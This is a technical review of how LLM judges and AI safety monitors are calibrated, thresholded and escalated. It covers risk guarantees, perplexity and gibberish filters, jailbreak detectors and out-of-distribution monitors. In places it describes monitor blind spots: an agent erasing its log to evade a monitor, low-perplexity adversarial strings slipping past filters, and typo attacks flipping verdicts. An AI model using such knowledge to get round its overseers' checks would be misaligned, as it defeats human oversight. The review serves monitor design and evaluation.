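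An operator who cannot quantify the harm of errors may prefer to guarantee a maximum risk. Early methods for LLM judges did not support such a guarantee. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the judge argue for every option in turn. They called a verdict certain if the judge's original choice was the only option whose average probability across these arguments passed a cut-off, which they picked by trying many values. Verdicts labeled certain were more accurate than the others, but the method did not limit the error rate on new items. A judge with a strong default answer might also look certain about a blank input by this measure.

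Picking the threshold that just meets the target on a labelled sample is unreliable, because the sample may contain unusually few errors. Brom drew thousands of calibration samples in each of 190 test settings and counted how often the chosen threshold missed its target on the full set of items. These thresholds missed the target significantly more than 5% of the time in 147 of the 190 settings. The average failure rate was between 29% and 48%, depending on the type of model.

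*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) sets confidence thresholds that guarantee a level of agreement with people about which of two responses is better. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also sets thresholds with a guarantee, but for factual questions, where the judge must decide whether an answer is correct without seeing the right answer. With a single threshold, this second method has five steps.

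1. Collect calibration items for which the correct verdict is known. Each experiment used 2,000 questions, half of them for calibration and half for testing.
2. Run the judge on every item and record its verdict and an uncertainty score. Here the score is the entropy of the probabilities for "True" and "False".
3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted items, m, and the wrong verdicts among them, w.
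4. Calculate an upper bound, U, on the true risk. This is the error rate at which w or fewer errors among m items would have only a 5% chance of occurring.
5. Among the thresholds whose upper bound is within the promised risk, choose the one that accepts the most items.

The bound in step 4, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the solution of

Σ C(m, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs from i = 0 to w and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. An invented calibration set shows the effect for a promised risk of at most 10%.

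| Accept at confidence of at least | Accepted | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.7% |

The method chooses a threshold of 0.90 rather than the 0.80 that the observed risk alone would suggest, because 36 errors in 400 items are still compatible with a true risk above 10%. Stricter risk limits require more labeled items. Even if the judge makes no errors, the gate must accept at least 59 calibration items to support a limit of 5%, and 299 to support a limit of 1%.

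Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each one could pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore tested a correction that makes the bound stricter for every candidate threshold. With the risk limit set at 20%, the correction cut one judge's coverage from 82% to 5% on one dataset and from 74% to 30% on another, but barely changed it on the two easier datasets. They consider the correction far too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items, and they used uncorrected thresholds for their main results.

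Learn then Test, whose guarantee held in all 190 of Brom's settings, avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order. It starts with the strictest one that has enough accepted items to pass and stops at the first failure. It can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The order is obvious for a single threshold but not for Badshah and colleagues' full method, which has two.

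When the judge is uncertain about an item, that full method searches the web and asks the judge again with the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains. Across four small judges, two answering models and four datasets, the error rate averaged over 100 random splits of the data stayed at or below the guaranteed level. However, the guarantee concerns how often the error rate from an individual calibration exceeds that level, which these averages do not measure.

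With the search step, one judge's coverage on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, rose from 5% to 74% at a promised risk of 20%. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence, but coverage still reached 57% in one of their controls, which gave the judge the same second prompt with the evidence left blank. Much of the gain on that dataset therefore came from the prompt. Perhaps a judge is more likely to call an answer wrong when it is shown no supporting evidence, and on hard questions that verdict is often correct.

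The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, even a bad one. If a judge is as confident when wrong as when right, few or no thresholds will pass, and the gate will accept little or nothing. The guarantee does require the calibration items and the future items to be independent draws from the same source, so it does not cover meaningless inputs if the calibration set contains none. Badshah and colleagues say that a change of task, judge or answering model requires a new calibration. When they repeated their web searches three months later, the search results had changed considerably, but the error rate stayed below the target.

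### Jev backed by a stronger judge

The most detailed test of escalation with a typed decision model is in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where Jev passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. The task was to pick the better of two responses. Because the order of the responses can affect the verdict, Jev saw each pair both ways round, and the researchers averaged its probabilities:

p(A) = ½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

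Here p₁(x, y) is the probability that Jev gives to x when x is shown before y. If A gets 0.96 and B gets 0.20 when each is shown first, then p(A) = ½ (0.96 + 0.80) = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, this pair would go to GPT-6.

The researchers chose that threshold using 96 labelled pairs. It was the most lenient value at which the two-judge system was no more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. They then applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs. Most came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The rest came from JudgeBench, which has harder problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The last two rows of the table come from a later live test, described below.

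| Pairs | Threshold | Jev alone | Jev with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee as a share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 0.90 | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |
| Live test, PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69% |
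| Live test, JudgeBench with new responses (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91% |

The system escalated 31.5% of the 1,610 pairs, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.7), at 41% of the fee. A system like this can be more accurate than its stronger judge because Jev is sometimes right where GPT-6 is wrong.

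The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, which depends on the benchmark's labels. A person who could not see those labels checked 29 RewardBench items on which only one of the two judges matched the label, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5. Better labels might therefore reduce or reverse the 0.9-point lead.

The same way of choosing a threshold failed with another stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It selected a threshold of 0.7, and the system lost 4.8 points of accuracy on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs. In simulations, the method lost more than the permitted two points in 40% to 50% of cases, however many labels it had. Requiring a lower confidence bound on the accuracy difference to stay within two points reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels.

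The live test used the stricter requirement, with 100 labelled pairs for each of two workloads on which Jev was weak. The resulting thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99, and the system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both workloads. But it escalated 74% of pairs overall and saved only a quarter of the fee. A gate should escalate often when the first judge is weak, but escalating this often leaves little reason to use that judge.

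Jev's confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this with RM-Bench, which presents answers with the same content in three styles. When both answers had the same style, Jev was 85.4% accurate, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 76.6% and the AUROC to 0.76. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. On the pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have given accuracy one point lower than GPT-6 alone. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 76% of the pairs.

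The result was worse on pairs from IFEval, an ordinary-looking test of whether a response obeys explicit formatting instructions, where the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.57. All three judges were confident but near chance on the chatbot responses with no source to check against, so no threshold would have helped there. The study did not test agents' logs, so these figures may not apply to a monitor that reads them.

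### Confident errors that other judges repeat

A stronger judge can correct only the errors it does not make itself. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 items from human-labeled benchmarks. Each item paired a text, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, with a criterion for judging it.

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items with graded criteria, 84 in all, and compared them with the other three judges' answers. Of those judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Judges with similar habits would often agree anyway, so the researchers also calculated how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, which predicted only 50.3% agreement. More expensive models from the same three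 companies repeated Jev's wrong answers 94.8% of the time, so their errors were not independent of Jev's either. The three inexpensive judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by another typed decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

Some of these errors may be defensible answers. Among items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also suggests that some labels are wrong. On 2,332 items where Jev's confidence was 1, Jev was marked wrong on about 50, and GPT-6 got the same mark as Jev, right or wrong, on all but two. Many of these items came from HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers. In a hand-checked sample from HaluEval, both judges had been marked wrong on 26 answers, but the evidence did not support the benchmark's label for 24 of them.

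Jev's less confident errors can be much easier to correct. On JudgeBench, where Jev's mean confidence was only 0.80, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. The benefit of escalation depends on the task and the stronger judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's simulations with the inexpensive judges, putting Jev first beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. But on seven of nine sets of items, this arrangement matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

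Checking a sample of accepted verdicts with another language model could therefore give false reassurance, because the second model may repeat the first one's confident errors. Human checks are more informative, although people may disagree about many of the same items. Neither study included meaningless inputs, so it is unknown whether the overlap is equally large on them.

### When the inputs change

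A threshold can fail on new material even if it came with a guarantee. Brom set thresholds for Jev on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted verdicts would be correct, then applied them to the same requests in 51 other languages or regional variants. The guarantee held in 8 of them. In each of the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds failed to meet it. Learn then Test did no better than the simplest method, because its guarantee covers only items like those used for calibration.

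Jev was still well calibrated in all of these locales, with an expected calibration error between 0.009 and 0.030. The promise failed because it left little room for accuracy to fall. Jev was about 96% accurate in English, so it could keep a 95% promise while accepting more than 99% of requests, but a loss of about one point was enough to break it. In the other locales, Jev lost between 0.3 and 9.4 points. A threshold based on costs might hold up better under such a change, since it requires only that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, for example, are still correct about 90% of the time. A low average calibration error does not ensure this at every level of confidence.

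Recalibrating on the new material can help. When Brom set thresholds for Laya separately in each locale, the methods with a statistical bound met their guarantee again, but the gate accepted fewer requests.

Ordinary typing errors can also make thresholds unreliable. Brom put keyboard errors in one word in ten, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. Jev's accuracy in English fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, yet 75% of the thresholds set on clean text no longer met the promised 95%. In Portuguese, only 15% of thresholds failed, probably because Jev's lower accuracy on clean text had already required stricter ones.

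Even new requests from the same dataset can differ enough from the original sample to make thresholds less reliable. A version of Laya with extra training was 97.5% accurate on the original sample and 96.5% accurate on requests outside it. On these new requests, 30% of its thresholds from Learn then Test failed to meet a 99% guarantee.

Deliberate changes are a harder test. For the same version of Laya, Brom searched for the single typing error that would most reduce the model's probability for its original answer. One such error changed 27.5% of 200 answers in Portuguese. Among all the answers that changed after up to three errors, the median confidence before the attack was 0.9999. A threshold, however, would apply to the confidence of the new answer. In three examples that Brom gives, this was 0.92, 0.90 and 0.33, so a threshold of 0.95 would have caught all of them. Confidence can also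 help against attacks written in ordinary language. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the harmful requests that an attack got past Jev on a content-moderation task all carried low confidence, so a threshold would have sent them to review.

### When some of the accepted inputs are meaningless

An invented example shows how meaningless inputs affect a promise. A gate promises a risk of at most 5%, and its actual risk on ordinary items is 3%. Then something changes, and a tenth of the items it accepts are meaningless. If 60% of the verdicts on those are wrong, the overall risk is

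0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.027 + 0.060 = 0.087

or 8.7%. The 60% is not extreme: for one version of Laya, the figure was 65.2% on confident verdicts about documents without their evidence.

More generally, let q be the share of accepted items that are meaningless, e₀ the risk on ordinary items, e₁ the risk on meaningless ones and α the promised limit. The promise holds as long as

q ≤ (α − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀)

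In the example, the limit is 0.02 / 0.57, or 3.5%. Improving the judge on ordinary items would help only a little. If e₀ fell from 3% to 1%, the limit would rise to 6.8%, still below the example's 10%.

The share q depends on how often the gate accepts meaningless inputs, which a null test can measure. Suppose that a tenth of incoming items are meaningless and that the gate accepts 70% of ordinary items. If it also accepts 70% of the meaningless ones, they make up a tenth of what it accepts, and the risk is 8.7%. If the judge's confidence usually drops when inputs are meaningless, so that the gate accepts only 5% of them, they make up 0.8% of accepted items. The risk is then about 3.4%, and the promise holds.

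Adding such inputs to the calibration set would extend the guarantee to them, but only in the proportion the operator expects. If the judge were equally confident about both kinds of input, the risk would be about 8.7% at every threshold, and a gate with a 5% risk limit would probably accept nothing, which would at least reveal the problem. The proportion may also change after calibration, for instance if a software fault starts cutting records short.

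A guarantee that holds overall may offer no protection for a particular kind of input. If 2% of accepted items were meaningless, the overall error rate would be 4.1%, within the guaranteed 5%, but 60% of the verdicts on the meaningless items would be wrong. An operator who wants protection for truncated records therefore needs a separate guarantee for them, calibrated on truncated records.

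## Thresholds on the input, and corrections for label bias

A confidence gate cannot catch a verdict on a meaningless input if the judge assigns that verdict high confidence. Some remedies therefore check the input before it reaches the judge, and others adjust the judge's output probabilities to remove a bias toward one label. Unlike retraining on truncated answers, these remedies leave the judge itself unchanged.

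### Rules for blank and malformed inputs

The simplest check is a fixed rule that blocks certain inputs before they reach the judge. It can test whether a field is empty apart from spaces and invisible characters, whether it holds a default such as "N/A", whether the file decodes properly, and whether the text fits in the judge's context window. The software should run these tests on the content alone, because the full prompt contains instructions and a policy even when the message is blank.

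A rule must also specify what happens to the inputs it rejects. The right action depends on why the content is missing.

| Input | Likely cause | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
| Blank chat message | The user pressed "send" too early | Pass it, or ask for a new message |
| Blank result from a tool | A search found nothing | Pass it, and judge the rest of the record |
| Blank log of an agent's actions | The logging failed, or something erased the log | Pause the agent and send the case to review |
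| File that does not decode | Damage, or an unusual format | Block it, and ask for another copy |
| Text longer than the judge's window | A long document | Split it into overlapping parts and judge each one |

If blank logs passed automatically, an agent able to erase its log could easily evade the monitor. Splitting long texts also has a drawback, because it can increase false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 parts (1 − 0.99²⁰).

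### Perplexity filters

Random characters and word salad take too many forms for a list of rules. Filters for them usually measure how surprising a text is to a language model. The standard measure is perplexity, PPL, which for a text of n tokens is given by

log PPL = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. A filter blocks any text whose perplexity exceeds a cut-off. An operator can set the cut-off from a sample of ordinary texts, for instance at the value that only 1% of them exceed.

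Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such a filter against a then-new attack on chatbots, which added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of harmful requests without the gibberish. The filter therefore let all of those requests through and was meant only to catch the added string. It caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models.

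The filter also stopped an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions. A second version, which flagged a text if any window of ten tokens was too surprising, stopped 8.9%, and 16% for one of the models. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to discard and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

Windows help because an average over a long text can hide a short anomaly. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token log have an average surprise (−log p) of 10, and the rest average 2. The whole log averages 2.08, which is hardly unusual, but a window on those ten tokens averages 10. Windows also made the filter harder to evade. When the attack searched for strings that were both effective and less surprising, almost all of them passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

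Perplexity is an imperfect measure of meaning. A long string of one repeated letter is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low, and a blank input has no tokens to measure. But a small typing error can raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, and doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045.

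Later work confirmed both weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that using perplexity alone could cause many false alarms. Instead, they trained a classifier and tuned its threshold on labelled examples.

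### Trained gibberish detectors

A gibberish detector is a classifier trained on examples of meaningful and meaningless text. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner*, the documentation for one such tool, defines gibberish to include random strings of words, text full of grammatical errors, and text that looks structured but lacks logical coherence. The scanner works only on English text.

According to the documentation, the model sometimes labels valid text as mild gibberish. If this happens, Protect AI advises users to raise the threshold or change which labels count as gibberish. Either change will also let more real gibberish through. The documentation gives speeds but no error rates, so an operator would have to measure both kinds of error on their own texts.

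### SENTRY and the uncertainty of the answering model

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) designed SENTRY to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that overcome a model's safety training. SENTRY uses the output of the model that answers the user. The researchers expected a model to give its own words high probabilities when it answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, and lower probabilities when it complies with a jailbreak. The method has four steps.

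1. The model generates the first ten tokens of its reply.
2. A keyword search looks for a refusal. If it finds one, the attack has failed.
3. For each token, SENTRY calculates the surprise, −ln pᵢ, and a weight wᵢ, which is larger if removing the token changes the meaning of the sentence more. The weights add up to one.
4. SENTRY flags the prompt if the weighted sum, Σ wᵢ(−ln pᵢ), exceeds a threshold.

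For two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.92 = 0.66. The paper calls this a weighted token entropy, but the score uses only the probability of the token that the model produced, whereas ordinary entropy uses the probabilities of all possible tokens.

The threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of harmless prompts exceed it. The researchers tested each answering model on 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector flagged.

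| Answering model | SENTRY: precision | SENTRY: recall | Llama Guard 3 1B: precision | Llama Guard 3 1B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 100% | 86% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 77% | 75% | 37% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 33% | 91% | 85% |

Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because it had to judge replies of only ten tokens. SENTRY's precision would be much lower in normal use, where jailbreaks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak, a filter that flags a quarter of harmless prompts would raise about 250 false alarms for every attack it caught. Vicuna has little safety training, so its poor result fits the researchers' explanation. Its replies to jailbreaks had slightly lower scores (0.16) than its replies to harmless prompts (0.19).

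Rubenbauer and colleagues tested attacks, not blank inputs or random characters. A chatbot would probably answer a blank message with a stock request for more information, which would get a low score and pass. Applying the score to a judge would not help much either. If the judge's verdict is a single token, the score is −ln p, which restates its confidence. A verdict of "safe" with probability 0.97 would score 0.03, whether or not the input meant anything.

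### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from a monitor's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such detectors help a guard model catch unfamiliar kinds of harm. Released guard models have been trained on most known kinds of harm, so the researchers trained their own guards on restricted data. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and false reports that a tool had worked.

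One detector measured perplexity, using a language model with extra training on safe conversations. The other used h, the activity in the guard's final hidden layer. It compared h with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of that activity over safe training conversations:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe conversations vary little. The researchers added a multiple of each detector's score to the guard's own score, and set the cut-off so the combined monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

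| Monitor | Average over seven kinds of failure | Jailbreaks | False reports about tools | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1 | 61.1 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 64.7 | 2.7 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7 | 70.0 | 0.7 | 97.8 |

The detectors helped considerably with jailbreaks but hardly at all with false reports about tools. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues found that only a few tokens in the conversations with false reports were surprising, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation diluted the signal. A windowed score might do better, but they did not test one.

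The last column shows how badly a detector can fail on an unfamiliar but harmless group. With the Mahalanobis detector, the monitor flagged nearly every Swahili conversation, although all of them were translations of safe English ones. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. However, an operator can make this fix only after noticing the group.

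The guard alone flagged no Swahili, but this may not show that it can judge the language, since it also missed almost all the false reports about tools. One would expect both results from a guard that returns "safe" whenever it detects no harm. Testing the guard on harmful Swahili conversations would show whether it can judge Swahili.

Taking the highest score from five guards did not improve detection, because their outputs were highly correlated. The average detection rate was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. The researchers also asked a general-purpose model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added this score to the guard's. Detection rose to 41.2%, a smaller gain than with the other detectors, but the monitor wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

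In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, T3, on about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful examples. T3 flags texts that lie unusually far from those prompts or in sparse regions between them. On OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, a version of T3 flagged 2.0% of safe texts while catching 95% of the offensive posts. The guard model DuoGuard flagged 75.2% of safe texts at the same detection rate.

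These figures probably overstate how well T3 recognises harm. The safe test texts came from the same collections of chatbot prompts as its training data, so T3 could do well by distinguishing social media posts from chatbot prompts. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts are short, ordinary-looking questions, the same version's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.58, while DuoGuard scored 0.84. T3 also did well in tests on 14 languages, but those tests had the same design. A detector that flagged every foreign text would have done well too, so the results do not establish that harmless foreign texts would pass.

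### Missed inputs and false alarms

Perplexity filters and fixed rules do not take the judge's question as input, so they cannot detect whether a text contains the answer. The table lists what each should catch, given how it works.

| Meaningless input | Fixed rule | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Catches it | Has nothing to measure |
| Placeholder or repeated characters | Catches the listed ones | Usually misses it, because the text is predictable |
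| Random characters or word salad | Misses most of it | Usually catches it |
| Document cut to fit the window | Catches it if the software reports the cut | Misses it |
| Complete-looking document without the evidence | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fluent nonsense | Misses it | Often misses it |

When a document looks complete but lacks the evidence, the question itself has to change, for example by adding "not enough information" to the options, though this has the limits described earlier.

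The false alarms fall mainly on people whose harmless texts look unusual to the filter's model, such as programmers, speakers of rare languages, people who make many typing errors and people who send scanned documents. An overall false alarm rate can hide this. If 1% of messages are in Swahili and the filter stops all of them, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. Operators should measure false alarms separately for each group they know about. They should also set the cut-off using the kind of material the monitor will read, especially for coding agents, whose logs consist largely of code.

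Unreadable text may still be harmful. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found strings that look like gibberish to people but make language models produce specific, coherent text.

### Dividing out the bias

Contextual calibration, the method from *Calibrate Before Use*, lets the judge see every input but corrects its probabilities for label bias. The operator first gives the judge a content-free input, such as a blank, and records the probability bⱼ of each label. For a real input with label probabilities pⱼ, the corrected probabilities are

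p′ⱼ = (pⱼ / bⱼ) / Σ (pₗ / bₗ)

Suppose a blank input gets 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and a real message gets 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the message's probabilities by the blank's gives 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 for "safe" and 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for "unsafe". The corrected probability of "safe" is 0.89 / 2.89 = 0.31, so the verdict changes to "unsafe". This happens because "safe" had a lower probability for the message than for the blank, and the correction treats that drop as evidence of harm.

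The correction is exact if the default adds a fixed amount to the gap between the scores, as in the earlier model b + e. With a default of b = 3.5 and evidence of e = −2, the uncorrected judge labeled a harmful text safe with a confidence of 0.82. Contextual calibration subtracts the 3.5, which leaves a gap of −2 and a correct verdict of "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.88. If the bias varies from one input to another, a correction based on a single blank cannot remove all of it.

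The result also depends on which blank the operator chooses. If the judge gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 on "N/A" but 0.6 on a single space, the corrected probability of "safe" for the same real message is 0.31 with the first blank and 0.73 with the second. The chosen blank itself always gets exactly 0.5 after correction, because the formula divides its probabilities by themselves. A corrected judge therefore automatically passes a null test on that blank, so the test has to use other meaningless inputs.

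### When "safe" is the right label for a blank

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased judge would give every label the same probability on a blank. This is plausible when the labels are "positive" and "negative", but much less so when they are "safe" and "unsafe".

Suppose 90% of messages are safe and the judge is well calibrated. A blank that provides no evidence should then get 0.9 for "safe", which is the base rate. A message that gets 0.8 contains some evidence of harm, but 80% of such messages are still safe. The corrected figure of 0.31 would be right only if safe and unsafe messages were equally common, and an operator who used it to block these messages would usually be wrong. If missed harm is serious enough to justify blocking them anyway, the operator can raise the threshold for "safe" instead, which blocks the same messages and keeps the probabilities calibrated.

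A judge may also call a blank safe because an empty message contains no harmful request. If it gives the blank a 0.99 probability of being safe, the correction lowers a real message's probability from 0.98 to 0.33. The correction would therefore distort this judge's other verdicts more than those of a judge less certain about blanks, even though its near-certainty is justified.

Another option is to estimate the bias from real inputs. Zhang and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over unlabelled inputs it has already scored, then divide each label's probability by its average raised to the power of 0.75, which removes only part of the preference. This avoids having to decide what score a blank input should get, but it assumes that no label is much more common than the others, which is false for most monitors. If a monitor correctly gives "safe" an average probability of 0.97, a typical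 message's score of 0.97 falls to 0.70 after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

This correction had mixed results. It raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points on three tasks, on top of the gain from rotating the list of options. But on a larger test of 46,320 decisions, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another, although the first model's calibration error fell slightly, from 0.049 to 0.042.

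*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used contextual calibration as a baseline for a small guard model. The tests used agents' logs and written policies in formats the guard had not seen in training. The table gives the expected calibration error for each method. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant, and Thermometer trains a second model to choose that constant. UniGuard's own method changes the training to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence.

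| Method | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Thermometer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| UniGuard's training method | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Contextual calibration roughly halved the error without any labelled examples, a good result for such a simple method, but the two methods that used further training did better. The comparison with the uncorrected guard is only approximate, because the table's rows probably come from different training runs. Temperature scaling cannot change a verdict, yet the guard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench was two points lower with it.

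F1 with contextual calibration differed from F1 with temperature scaling by at most 0.3 points on any benchmark, so contextual calibration seems to have changed the guard's confidence much more than its verdicts. Benchmarks tend to contain a far larger share of harmful items than a monitor normally receives, which favours a method that treats the labels as equally likely. Before using the correction, an operator should test it on a sample with a realistic share of harmful items.
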